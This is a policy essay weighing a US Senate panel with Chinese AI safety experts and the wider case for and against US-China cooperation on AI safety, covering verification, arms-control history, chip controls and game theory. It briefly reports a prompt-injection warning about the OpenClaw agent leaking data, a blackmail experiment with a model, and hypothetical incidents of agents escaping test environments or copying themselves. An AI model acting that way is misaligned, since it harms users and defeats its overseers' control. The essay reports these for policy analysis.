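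Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, and Chinese practice has changed since then. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that China's main AI standards body has set up a working group on AI safety, and that a major state-backed tester has expanded its tests to cover frontier risks and AI agents. The newsletter's headlines in September 2026 included a third version of the national safety framework and a warning from the AI regulator about loss of control and biological risks.

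Chinese agencies can also act fast, as Xue said. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, became popular in China, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned in mid-March that hidden instructions on web pages can make the agent leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" on using OpenClaw, and the phrase got over a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI.

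But these warnings were mostly about leaks, malicious plug-ins and misinformation. The Capitol panel was about losing control of AI, a risk that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked as a medium-to-low priority in a report because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, which summarizes the report, also says the think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Xue's statement that China "recognizes the AI risks" is true, but it would have been more useful to hear how officials rank them.

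### Would translations or American specialists do as well?

Congress could have learned everything in the last few paragraphs from English-language sources. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University translates Chinese writing on AI in ChinAI, which has hundreds of issues, including *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, that anyone can search for free. Specialists can also travel to China themselves. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what three contributors saw when they went to Shanghai for China's main AI conference.

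Even the Chinese point of view is available in English. For instance, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains why Chinese buyers might hesitate over the Nvidia chips Washington had agreed to sell them. The chips must pass through the United States for testing, which makes people in China worry about tampering and backdoors.

An American specialist is the better witness for facts about Chinese rules, because she can attend the hearing in person, answer hostile questions and talk about censorship without risking her job. Xue gave a shorter, more flattering version of what such a specialist would have said.

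Chinese experts are more useful for what nobody has written down. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that documents may miss "implementation nuances or unpublished contextual information", and suggest interviewing experts as a next step. For example, a translator can spot that the mention of chemical and biological weapons disappeared from the draft standard. Somebody who sits on Chinese committees might know whether an official objected, which would be alarming, or whether the drafters just thought the subject belonged in another document.

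Xue might refuse to answer such a question on a livestream, or give a bland answer. He might say more in private, but outsiders couldn't check it. The problem didn't arise at the panel because Sanders asked broad questions and did not press for details about Chinese regulation. Lawmakers can probably learn something extra from Chinese experts, but only if they read the translations first and ask about what they don't cover.

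One partial exception came in April, when Zeng said that he wanted to stop superintelligence. Many Americans assume that nobody in China would want to. Specialists already knew his position because he had signed a public statement to that effect, but it was likely news to much of the audience. People also tend to find a position more convincing when they hear it from someone in person than when they see that person's signature on a statement.

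### Does contact help cautious people in China?

The best evidence that it can is the history of China's AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it resulted from years of effort by "policy entrepreneurs", well-connected people who promote an idea until the government takes it up. Carnegie names Xue, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. They developed their plans while taking part in international discussions of frontier AI risks, and the foreign institutes probably gave them a useful model to point to at home.

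*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) says the new association faces obstacles in turning its ambition into influence. The Carnegie Endowment notes that in the same period China increasingly treated AI as an engine of economic growth, even as it began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, the association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The conference also produced an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found it unclear how anyone would carry them out.

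There are more encouraging signs from companies in 2026. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and, in October, curbs on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Staged releases and curbs are better evidence than speeches, because they can cost a company users. (Curbs on Moonshot's own service don't affect copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.)

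It's hard to say how much of this is due to contact with foreigners. Moonshot may have been embarrassed by the British and American test, worried about American sanctions, or under pressure from its own regulators. The OpenClaw warnings show that Chinese agencies will act on a visible problem at home without foreign encouragement. AI has also become more dangerous everywhere, which would make sensible people more cautious even if they had never met.

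Contact between governments has probably changed one Chinese position. A former Biden administration official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave American proposals for AI talks "a cold shoulder" but later agreed to talk. The official isn't sure whether the Americans "wore them down or won them over", and thinks Beijing also noticed that the world expected leadership and that talking had little downside. Persistence may have worked, but agreeing to talk about AI risks is a much smaller concession than holding back a model.

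The counterargument is that Chinese experts have influence only when caution already suits the Communist Party. China Media Project argues that the Party's goal of using AI to build national strength puts "serious constraints" on scientists and companies. If so, American attention can do little for Xue and Zeng, and might make them look too close to a foreign power.

A supporter of engagement could reply that advisers can be useful without changing Xi's mind. Most safety decisions are technical, such as which dangers a test must cover, and an official with no strong view may well accept the experts' suggestions. The panel also doesn't seem to have harmed Xue. His institute advertised his appearance, and in the summer he spoke alongside Yoshua Bengio at Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai.

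Still, there is no sign that the panel changed a Chinese decision. The policy entrepreneurs Carnegie describes needed years, and one evening with a single senator was unlikely to add much. The panel might even have helped Chinese skeptics of cooperation, who could point out that a member of Trump's cabinet had attacked the event before it began. This premise has the weakest evidence, since it is plausible for long-running contact between specialists but close to a guess for a public panel.

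### Why safety research can help a rival

Some work on AI safety also makes AI better. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. This makes the model less likely to say something harmful, but also much more helpful and therefore easier to sell.

Testing has a similar side effect. To find out whether a model could do something dangerous, testers have to get its best performance out of it, and the techniques they use can work on other tasks too. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many problems. If a laboratory shares its latest techniques, a rival can use them to get better results from its own models.

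Other research exposes weaknesses. Estimating how much damage an AI could do to the American power grid requires knowing where the grid is vulnerable, and an attacker would want the same information.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, sort research by how serious these problems are. They ask whether working together would advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, reveal other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do deliberate harm, such as planting a backdoor. They apply the four questions to four areas:

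| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up or pull ahead | Reveals sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as shared safety procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification, such as proving how much computing power a company used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
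| Infrastructure, such as a shared computing center | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Verification is nearly as safe, since it confirms a claim one side has already made instead of discovering something new. Under the 1992 Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other's planes photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data center could still notice more than they should, or one side could build a secret way to cheat into the tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

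Infrastructure ranks lowest because it has so many uses. A computing center that two countries build for safety experiments can also be used to train a dangerous model, although each side would be more likely to notice than if the other had trained it alone.

The ratings are the judgments of 22 people, some of whom have a stake in cooperation. Bengio helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and two others work for the nonprofit that runs them. The group rated no area as high-risk, which a hawk might find suspicious. But the ranking of the areas is convincing, and the reasons given for it can be checked. Sharing something safe and useful also has a good precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons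 worked.

A bigger gap in the table is alignment, the work of giving an AI the right goals. Krueger thinks alignment is the central unsolved problem, so a solution would be the most valuable safety knowledge anyone could share. It would also make AI far more useful to an army. Whether Americans should share it with China depends on what they fear more, Chinese AI that nobody controls or powerful AI that the Chinese government controls completely. Tegmark's argument at the panel is based on fearing the first more. Many China hawks worry more about the second, so they would be least willing to share the most important safety research.

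### What to discuss and what to leave out

Siddiqui and colleagues compared American and Chinese documents on AI and found strong agreement that AI should be reliable, that users should know how a system works, and that AI can itself help with safety. Agreement was moderate on dangerous abilities and most kinds of testing, and weak on privacy and legal liability. Much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has rescinded, so the overlap may be smaller now.

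They recommend a different forum for each subject:

- Governments should discuss how to test models for abilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals.
- Standards bodies should work on the reliability of ordinary commercial products.
- Industry groups should bring Chinese companies into work on labeling AI-generated content.
- Unofficial dialogues should take up newer ideas, such as registering powerful models or using AI to test other AI.

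Their advice to governments is in tension with the table, because tests for dangerous abilities are among the riskier things to share. Abilities that threaten national security are a natural subject for governments to discuss, but knowledge about them is also especially sensitive. Governments could resolve this by sharing less of that knowledge. For example, two governments could agree that every powerful model must be tested for whether it can help with biological weapons, and agree on what counts as failing, without showing each other the test questions or the tricks for getting a model to answer them.

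In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander proposed similar limits for the official talks. The talks would cover cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests for these problems before releasing a model and how it reduces them. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. It means that each country acts for its own reasons and neither makes its safety measures depend on the other's.

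They would keep three subjects off the table:

- **Chip export controls.** Neither side should trade chips for safety promises, and Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.
- **China's policy of publishing its models.** Beijing would take pressure on this as an attack on its competitiveness, and the Trump administration encourages American companies to publish models too.
- **Chinese access to the best American models.** Chinese institutions could use them to find and repair flaws in their own computers, but the idea is "politically radioactive" in Washington.

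Americans with quite different views see sense in leaving out chips. Chris McGuire wants "maximum pressure" on export controls and doubts that Beijing will negotiate in good faith, but he still supports a narrow safety dialogue in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Chinese participants may be harder to persuade, since the researchers at Fudan University call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks on AI.

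Excluding published models is a bigger problem, because they are the most likely way for a Chinese safety failure to reach Americans. MacCarthy and Schonander would allow joint technical work on making these models more secure, but their agenda doesn't cover the decision whether to publish them. That decision matters more than any safeguard, because nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that still work once a user controls the model.

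A lawmaker has an advantage over a diplomat here. A senator who asks Xue or Zeng whether China should publish the weights of a model that can attack computer networks isn't negotiating, so Beijing has less reason to treat the question as a threat. The experts would also have views to offer, since published models were a topic at the Shanghai forum where Xue spoke, and Concordia AI ran an article in September on whether it is safe for China to publish its best models.

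### A safe example, a risky one, and the panel

American and Chinese experts could try to agree on what counts as an AI incident. They might list an agent that leaves its test environment, a model that copies itself to another computer, and an AI-enabled attack on a hospital, then decide how serious each must be before one country tells the other. This wouldn't improve anybody's models or give either side special help, because both already know that such things can happen, and the experts can write the definition without describing any real flaw. The main risk is that each side argues for a definition that covers the other's accidents but not its own. That is a common problem in writing standards, and Americans would see it happening. The definition would be useful right away, since the two governments have announced a channel for AI incidents without saying what an incident is.

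Suppose the same experts want to test together whether a new American model can shut down a power grid. A realistic test needs details of how a real grid works and where it is weak. The Chinese team would learn how American testers get the best performance out of a model, and might get access to a version without safeguards. Someone could copy the methods, keep the grid details for later, or tamper with the testing software so that it misses something. All four risks are present, and the grid details alone would be enough reason to refuse. The two teams could still compare general methods on a made-up network with no connection to a real one, though even then the Americans should keep their best techniques to themselves.

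Almost everything that Sanders's guests said in April falls on the safe side of this line. Krueger explained in general terms why alignment is unsolved. Tegmark described a blackmail experiment without saying how to set one up, and said that his field was failing to understand AI models, which is no help to a rival. Xue summarized published regulations. Zeng made the most technical remark when he mentioned his institute's tests for 94 classes of AI safety threat. Those tests count as an evaluation, but he gave only the number and the general finding, and the information went from China to the United States.

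Xue's proposal for "safe zones" needs more care because it covers technology and protocols as well as safety standards. The version published by the Institute for AI International Governance describes the protocols as "protocols for emergencies". Standards and emergency protocols are about the safest things for rivals to work on together. "Technology" could mean a tool for checking that a company has kept a promise, which is fairly safe, or a better method of training models to follow instructions, which would help whoever has it build stronger AI. Somebody would have to ask Xue which he meant before any American laboratory joined such a project.

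## The case against: whether China would exploit talks and American restraint

A China hawk could accept that AI is dangerous and that Xue and Zeng are sincere, and still think Sanders was wrong to invite them. The argument has four premises. China would break any agreement that such conversations led to. The country with the best AI sets the rules for everybody else, so the United States would give up influence as well as technology by slowing down. China steals what technology it can from American companies and guards its own, so it gains more from openness than the United States does. And inviting Chinese experts to speak on a panel in the Capitol makes a repressive state look more legitimate.

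The complaints about theft and standing apply to the panel itself, while the worries about broken promises and a lost lead apply to agreements and slowdowns, which a panel could at most encourage. The Washington Post conflates the two in an editorial headline, quoted by Pekingnology, that calls cooperation both a fantasy and dangerous. Talking about cooperation that will never happen mostly wastes time. It becomes dangerous if Americans hold back in the hope that China will follow, or if they give something away in the talks themselves.

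### Would Beijing keep its promises?

In his Wall Street Journal newsletter, Butler argues that America should not collaborate with China on AI. He thinks China's government has shown how it uses technology by repressing minorities with it, and that it wants to replace the United States as the leading power. He also disputes the Cold War analogy that Sanders and Tegmark rely on. He grants that the superpowers limited nuclear weapons "to some extent", but says "the Soviets frequently flouted agreements" and that only "credible American force" made them comply.

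Butler gives no examples, but Soviet violations of two 1972 treaties are good ones. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its secret program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat, and Russia's president did not admit the truth until 1992. The Soviet Union also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defense. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and Moscow denied the violation until 1989.

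The record on nuclear missiles is better. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, while inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and kept watch outside a missile factory. Inspections ended in 2001. The US government says Russia later developed a missile that the treaty banned. It accused Russia publicly in 2014 and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

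Butler is right that the Soviets cheated, but force is a poor explanation of when they did. The United States had thousands of nuclear warheads throughout the years when Soviet scientists were making anthrax, but the biological weapons treaty had no system of inspection. At Krasnoyarsk, the Americans got their way by finding the radar and refusing to conclude a new arms treaty until Moscow dealt with it. This history is still not very comforting for anyone who wants an AI treaty, because AI resembles biology more than missiles. The same laboratory can do harmless and forbidden work, and an outsider may not be able to tell which it is doing.

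China's record on a comparable promise is mixed. In September 2015, as Washington prepared sanctions over hacking, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. By mid-2016, the security company FireEye had recorded a steep fall in break-ins by Chinese groups, although the fall had begun in 2014, before the agreement. Late in 2018, during a trade war, American officials said China was violating the agreement.

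A hawk would say that such a promise lasts only until breaking it becomes worthwhile, and in AI that might be when the promise matters most. A supporter of engagement could reply that a year or two of partial compliance was better than none, and that the United States gave up little to get it. That reply is decent for a pledge not to steal, but weaker for a pause in AI development, because the United States would give up a lot.

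Hotlines to China have also been unreliable. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, the US ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to pick up the phone. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, and Beijing said Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Chinese leaders apparently treat answering as a favor to withhold when they are angry. But some calls do get through. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, reached his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to say that the United States was not about to attack. Calls on the channel for AI incidents could easily go unanswered in a crisis too, but a warning that explains how to stop a runaway agent is useful to the recipient even if nobody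 replies.

The usual remedy for mistrust is verification. If the two countries agreed to limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model, the largest data centers would be fairly easy to find, because they use about as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces and are visible to satellites. Counting the chips would be harder. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, the former White House official David Feith (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Outsiders are not ready to police a limit if they cannot estimate the number of smuggled chips to within a factor of five.

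Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing, since the same chips can run an existing model for customers or train a new one. Researchers have proposed tools for checking this, but no government has yet relied on one to enforce a treaty. A laboratory could also improve an existing model using too little computing power to attract attention, and it could hide a finished model on a few drives.

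Some of the missing tools for checking an AI agreement may come from people who want to compete harder. Dmitri Alperovitch (2026), in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, supports the House bill on location tracking for advanced chips, and he says the tracking can work without a GPS receiver in the chip. He wants to catch smugglers, but anyone checking an AI agreement would want the same information, although it would not cover Huawei's chips or chips already in China.

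For now, the hawks are right to oppose any deep limit on AI training, because neither country could verify it well enough. They have a weaker case against agreements that would do the United States little harm if China cheated, such as a shared definition of an AI incident or a promise to test whether models can help people make biological weapons.

### What a slowdown would cost

*Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, a Washington Examiner editorial on Sanders's call to halt data centers, says that China would certainly not slow down in return. It argues that safety standards and international rules "tend to follow power, not precede it". Senator Banks made a similar point at a June hearing, saying that the leading nation in AI "will set the terms of the world's economy" (Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*).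 The worry is partly about values. According to Stoll, the Trump adviser David Sacks warned that if America lost, other countries would build on Chinese models, which he says enforce censorship.

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) presents the Capitol panel as part of a Chinese effort to shape AI rules. It mentions the panel alongside a UN meeting a week later, where a Chinese vice minister promoted his country's role in AI governance. Catherine Thorbecke, in a column republished by Jewish World Review, writes that Chinese officials do see rule-writing as geopolitical leverage, but also fear that Washington will use AI safety as an excuse for more restrictions. She concludes that the two countries need guardrails both can live with, because China will not accept American ones as they are.

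How much the United States has to lose depends on the size of its lead, which looked large at the end of 2026. On 27 October the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a harder version of its index, with most of the score now based on tests whose questions or answers are private. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro got 46. By early December the new Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points, while Kimi, the best Chinese model, was twelfth with 47. The Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) reported these later scores in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") and noted that Kimi had ranked fourth on the old tests.

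Changing the tests explains part of the drop. When Artificial Analysis switched to the new version, the lead over the best open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights or plans to) rose from 3 points to 12. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they measure long coding and research tasks that the old ones neglected. New American releases then widened the lead from 12 points to 18 within six weeks, on nearly the same tests. A new Chinese release could narrow it again.

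Estimates in months are easier to interpret. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

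The lead looks very small on other measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found in April that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low of around 3% in October. But a percentage gap depends heavily on the test. Two models that can both answer nearly every question will get similar scores even if one can do much harder work. A lead of seven to nine months is a reasonable estimate for late 2026, and it may be slightly low because none of the estimates in months covers the newest American models.

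US chip controls are one reason for America's lead. Feith told the Senate that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Alperovitch quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying that his company's problem was never money but "the embargo on high-end chips".

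Kyle Chan is less sure that the controls will work for long. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), he says they have slowed Chinese AI but are unlikely to stop it, and have pushed Beijing to build its own chip industry. Nvidia alone had 90% or more of the Chinese market before 2023, but Chinese chips had nearly 41% in 2025. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels and electric cars without comparable controls, so it would have tried to make its own chips anyway. He is probably right about Beijing's intentions. But a Chinese laboratory that can buy Nvidia's chips has much less reason to help Huawei improve, so Chan is probably right that the controls sped up China's chipmaking.

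These numbers count against Xue's claim that there is no US-China race. According to Chan, China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the American controls, especially on chips. The Chinese government evidently thinks it matters who is ahead, since it is making such an effort to catch up. Xue's claim is also convenient for the country that is behind, because if there is no race, the country that is ahead loses nothing by slowing down.

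If China is seven months behind and does not speed up, the United States could spend two months on extra safety tests and still be five months ahead. Alperovitch would object that AI will soon speed up its own improvement, and that the first country to reach that point may gain a lead that nobody can ever close. Qi also sees self-improving AI as a possible reason the American lead is growing. If they are right, a two-month pause could badly weaken the American position. But self-improving AI is also what Krueger and Tegmark most fear losing control of, so a pause might be most needed just when it would do the most harm to the American lead.

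A lead in AI is also probably not the only thing that lets a country shape the rules. The European Union has no AI company to rival the leading American ones, but American technology companies changed how they handle data around the world because of its privacy law, since they wanted European customers. A large market gives a government influence even if its companies are behind, and the United States would still have a huge market after a short pause.

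Above all, the United States can talk to China about AI safety without slowing AI development. The Trump administration has done so since the spring without slowing American companies at all. Critics had reason to connect talks with a slowdown, though, because Sanders's bills make clear that he wants one.

### Theft and one-sided openness

Thirteen days before the Capitol panel, a House committee held a hearing on Chinese AI titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the select committee on China, said China was willing to "buy what they can, and steal what they cannot", the South China Morning Post reported. In *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), published the same day, the select committee accused China of using smuggling networks to get restricted chips and "industrial-scale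 fraud" to copy American models.

The evidence for smuggling comes largely from prosecutors. In March they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with diverting servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. Moolenaar (2026), in *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement*, put the case at $2.5 billion and said it would be the largest export control violation in American history. In an earlier case, a Texas businessman and his company exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to Alperovitch, who testified at the hearing. The Super Micro charges are unproven, but the general pattern is well documented.

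Copying a model through distillation takes many accounts with an American AI service but no smuggling. Mahmood (2026) told the committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Chinese developer MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of those exchanges.

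Mahmood, who works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, thinks Chinese AI is "largely founded" on copying. He argues that independent work could not explain why Chinese models stay so consistently a few months behind. But the lag has not been very consistent, ranging from four to 14 months according to Epoch AI. Chan, another witness, also wanted to stop the copying, but said that copying could improve a model only to a limited extent. He pointed to original techniques in published Chinese research that American researchers recognize as real advances.

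If Mahmood is right, the case against a slowdown also becomes weaker. If American companies paused, Chinese rivals that mostly copy American models could catch up, but they would struggle to get far ahead without anything new to copy. It is therefore hard for hawks to argue both that China copies nearly everything and that it would race past a paused America.

Traditional spying may be more dangerous than copying answers. In January a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Mahmood worries even more about the theft of a model's weights, which would let China run an exact copy. He also says that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degrees in China, and that Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services. That law puts pressure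 on people with family in China, but a first degree from a Chinese university is not evidence of spying.

Representative Harrigan's complaint about the blocked sale of Manus concerns openness rather than theft. In the post that Fox News quoted, he added that the deal was "already done and closed" when Beijing stopped it, and that Beijing kept the founders from leaving the country during its review.

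China and the United States both protect their AI companies. Washington reviews foreign takeovers, restricts chip sales and has limited foreign access to some of Anthropic's models. Chinese companies are more open with their models. Chan told the committee that many of them publish their weights along with detailed technical reports, while most of the best American models are closed. American companies can use these open models, and Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. The Manus case shows that Beijing will sacrifice foreign investment to keep control of a company, but it doesn't show that Americans lose by listening to a Chinese professor.

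The livestream offered little opportunity for the kinds of theft the hearing covered. Smugglers need someone to ship them chips, copying a model requires access to it, and a spy needs a password or an insider. Sanders gave Xue and Zeng none of these. They could have learned which dangers worried him, but he had already written about those in the Wall Street Journal.

Any later contact carries a greater risk. Ding's thefts began after he met Chinese intelligence officers, according to Mahmood, and a private dinner or follow-up visit gives a recruiter more opportunity than a video call does. Stoll also reports that Tsinghua has been linked to Chinese cyber-espionage, so congressional staff would be wise to treat attachments from the university with care. The sharing of technical information that Sanders proposed in May (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) could include training methods that would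 strengthen Chinese models.

Not every witness at the April hearing concluded that Americans should stop talking to China. Chan, an American, recommended that the two countries consider common safety protocols and a way to warn each other about suspicious use of their models. He thought criminals might combine American and Chinese models to get around the safeguards on each. He made the recommendation to a Republican-chaired hearing two weeks before critics attacked Sanders for a similar conversation.

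### Lending standing to a repressive state

Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026) objects to "the platforming of representatives from our greatest adversary" before discussing Sanders's policies. The columnist thinks the invitation was wrong whatever Xue and Zeng said. AEI complains that advocates of privacy and democracy, who are usually quick to criticize AI, did not protest the invitation.

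Americans accept much higher-profile meetings with Chinese officials. A bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer met Xi in Beijing in October 2023, and Trump received Xi on a state visit in September 2026. If conversation gives the Chinese government standing, these meetings gave it far more than a panel with two academics on a screen. Anyone who objects to the panel on this ground alone should object even more to the state visit, but few of Sanders's critics objected to it.

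They could answer that diplomacy is different because a president has to deal with whoever governs China and can ask for something in return, such as farm purchases or the incident channel. Sanders did not have to invite anyone, and he got no concessions. The distinction is fair, but a rule based on it would also exclude most academic conferences. Sanders thanked his guests for getting up early and asked them about AI. He did not present them as representatives of Beijing whom Americans should honor.

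The Human Rights Foundation's *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) offers a better version of the objection. It warns that the lack of visible opposition to AI in China is not evidence that the public agrees. The Chinese government has silenced independent journalists, labor advocates and human rights lawyers who challenge harm from AI. A panel with two scholars whom Beijing tolerates can therefore mislead Americans into thinking they have heard what Chinese people want.

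Sanders left himself open to this criticism because he asked Xue how China regulates AI and protects children, and did not ask about surveillance or the minorities whom Butler mentions. The foundation, however, urges "clear-eyed caution" about cooperation, not a ban on it, so Sanders could have met much of the objection by asking one question about surveillance or adding an exiled Chinese human rights lawyer to the panel. Xue and Zeng might have refused to appear with such a person, but their refusal would also have been informative to the audience.

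### Can talking change a decision to race?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show when consultation could matter. In a simple example, the United States and China each decide whether to hold back on superintelligence or race to build it. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a government likes the outcome more.

In the first version, each government expects to control whatever it builds, so the best outcome is to race alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

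| Invented payoffs | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 5 |
| **US races** | US 5, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in either case, and so does China. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

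In the second version, each government fears that even the winner might lose control, so racing alone is worth only 3 and holding back together is worth 4. Game theorists call this an assurance game:

| Invented payoffs | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 4, China 4 | US 0, China 3 |
| **US races** | US 3, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Now the best choice for the United States depends on what it expects China to do. It should hold back if it is sure China will, because it then gets 4 instead of 3, and race if it is sure China will race. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. When *p* rises from 40% to 60%, the value of holding back rises from 1.6 to 2.4, while the value of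 racing rises only from 1.8 to 2.2. A conversation that raised American confidence in Chinese restraint by that much would change the best choice from racing to holding back.

No such conversation would help in the prisoner's dilemma. For the United States, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, which is always more. Greater trust makes racing even more tempting, because the United States would expect to race alone.

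Persuasion is also hard in the assurance game, for a reason the game theorist Robert Aumann gave in 1990. A China that planned to race would still want the United States to hold back, because its payoff would be 3 instead of 1. So it would promise restraint whether or not it meant it, and a sensible American would discount the promise. Statements by Chinese experts are a little more informative when they go against government policy, as Zeng's call to stop superintelligence did. MIRI has collected others, including one from 2025 in which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argued that the two countries should build trust and face existential dangers together. But these experts don't decide what China builds. An action that required Beijing to give something up, such as letting inspectors into a data center, would be much better evidence.

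Technical talks could help even in a prisoner's dilemma, by changing the payoffs. Suppose both countries sign an agreement under which a country caught cheating loses 4 points through sanctions or retaliation. If the chance of getting caught is 75%, the expected penalty is 3 points, so racing alone is worth 5 − 3, or 2. That is less than the 3 each country gets when both hold back, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But if the chance is only 25%, racing alone is still worth 4, and both countries will cheat. This is why work on verification matters more to a skeptic than any expression of goodwill. Experts from both countries would have to do that work together, since neither government would accept the other's inspection tools on trust.

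The two governments might also see the situation differently. If American leaders feared losing control of AI but Chinese leaders were confident of keeping it, China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States would have to race as well. Hawks usually worry about this case, but the reverse is just as possible. Trump told the United Nations that the country that wins superintelligence "wins", and Alperovitch told Congress that the first country to build self-improving AI may stay ahead forever. Both descriptions fit the prisoner's dilemma, so an American leader who believes them would not hold back even if Xue and Zeng proved that China would. He would first have to believe that the winner could lose control, and Krueger and Tegmark were more important to the panel for making that case than the Chinese guests were.
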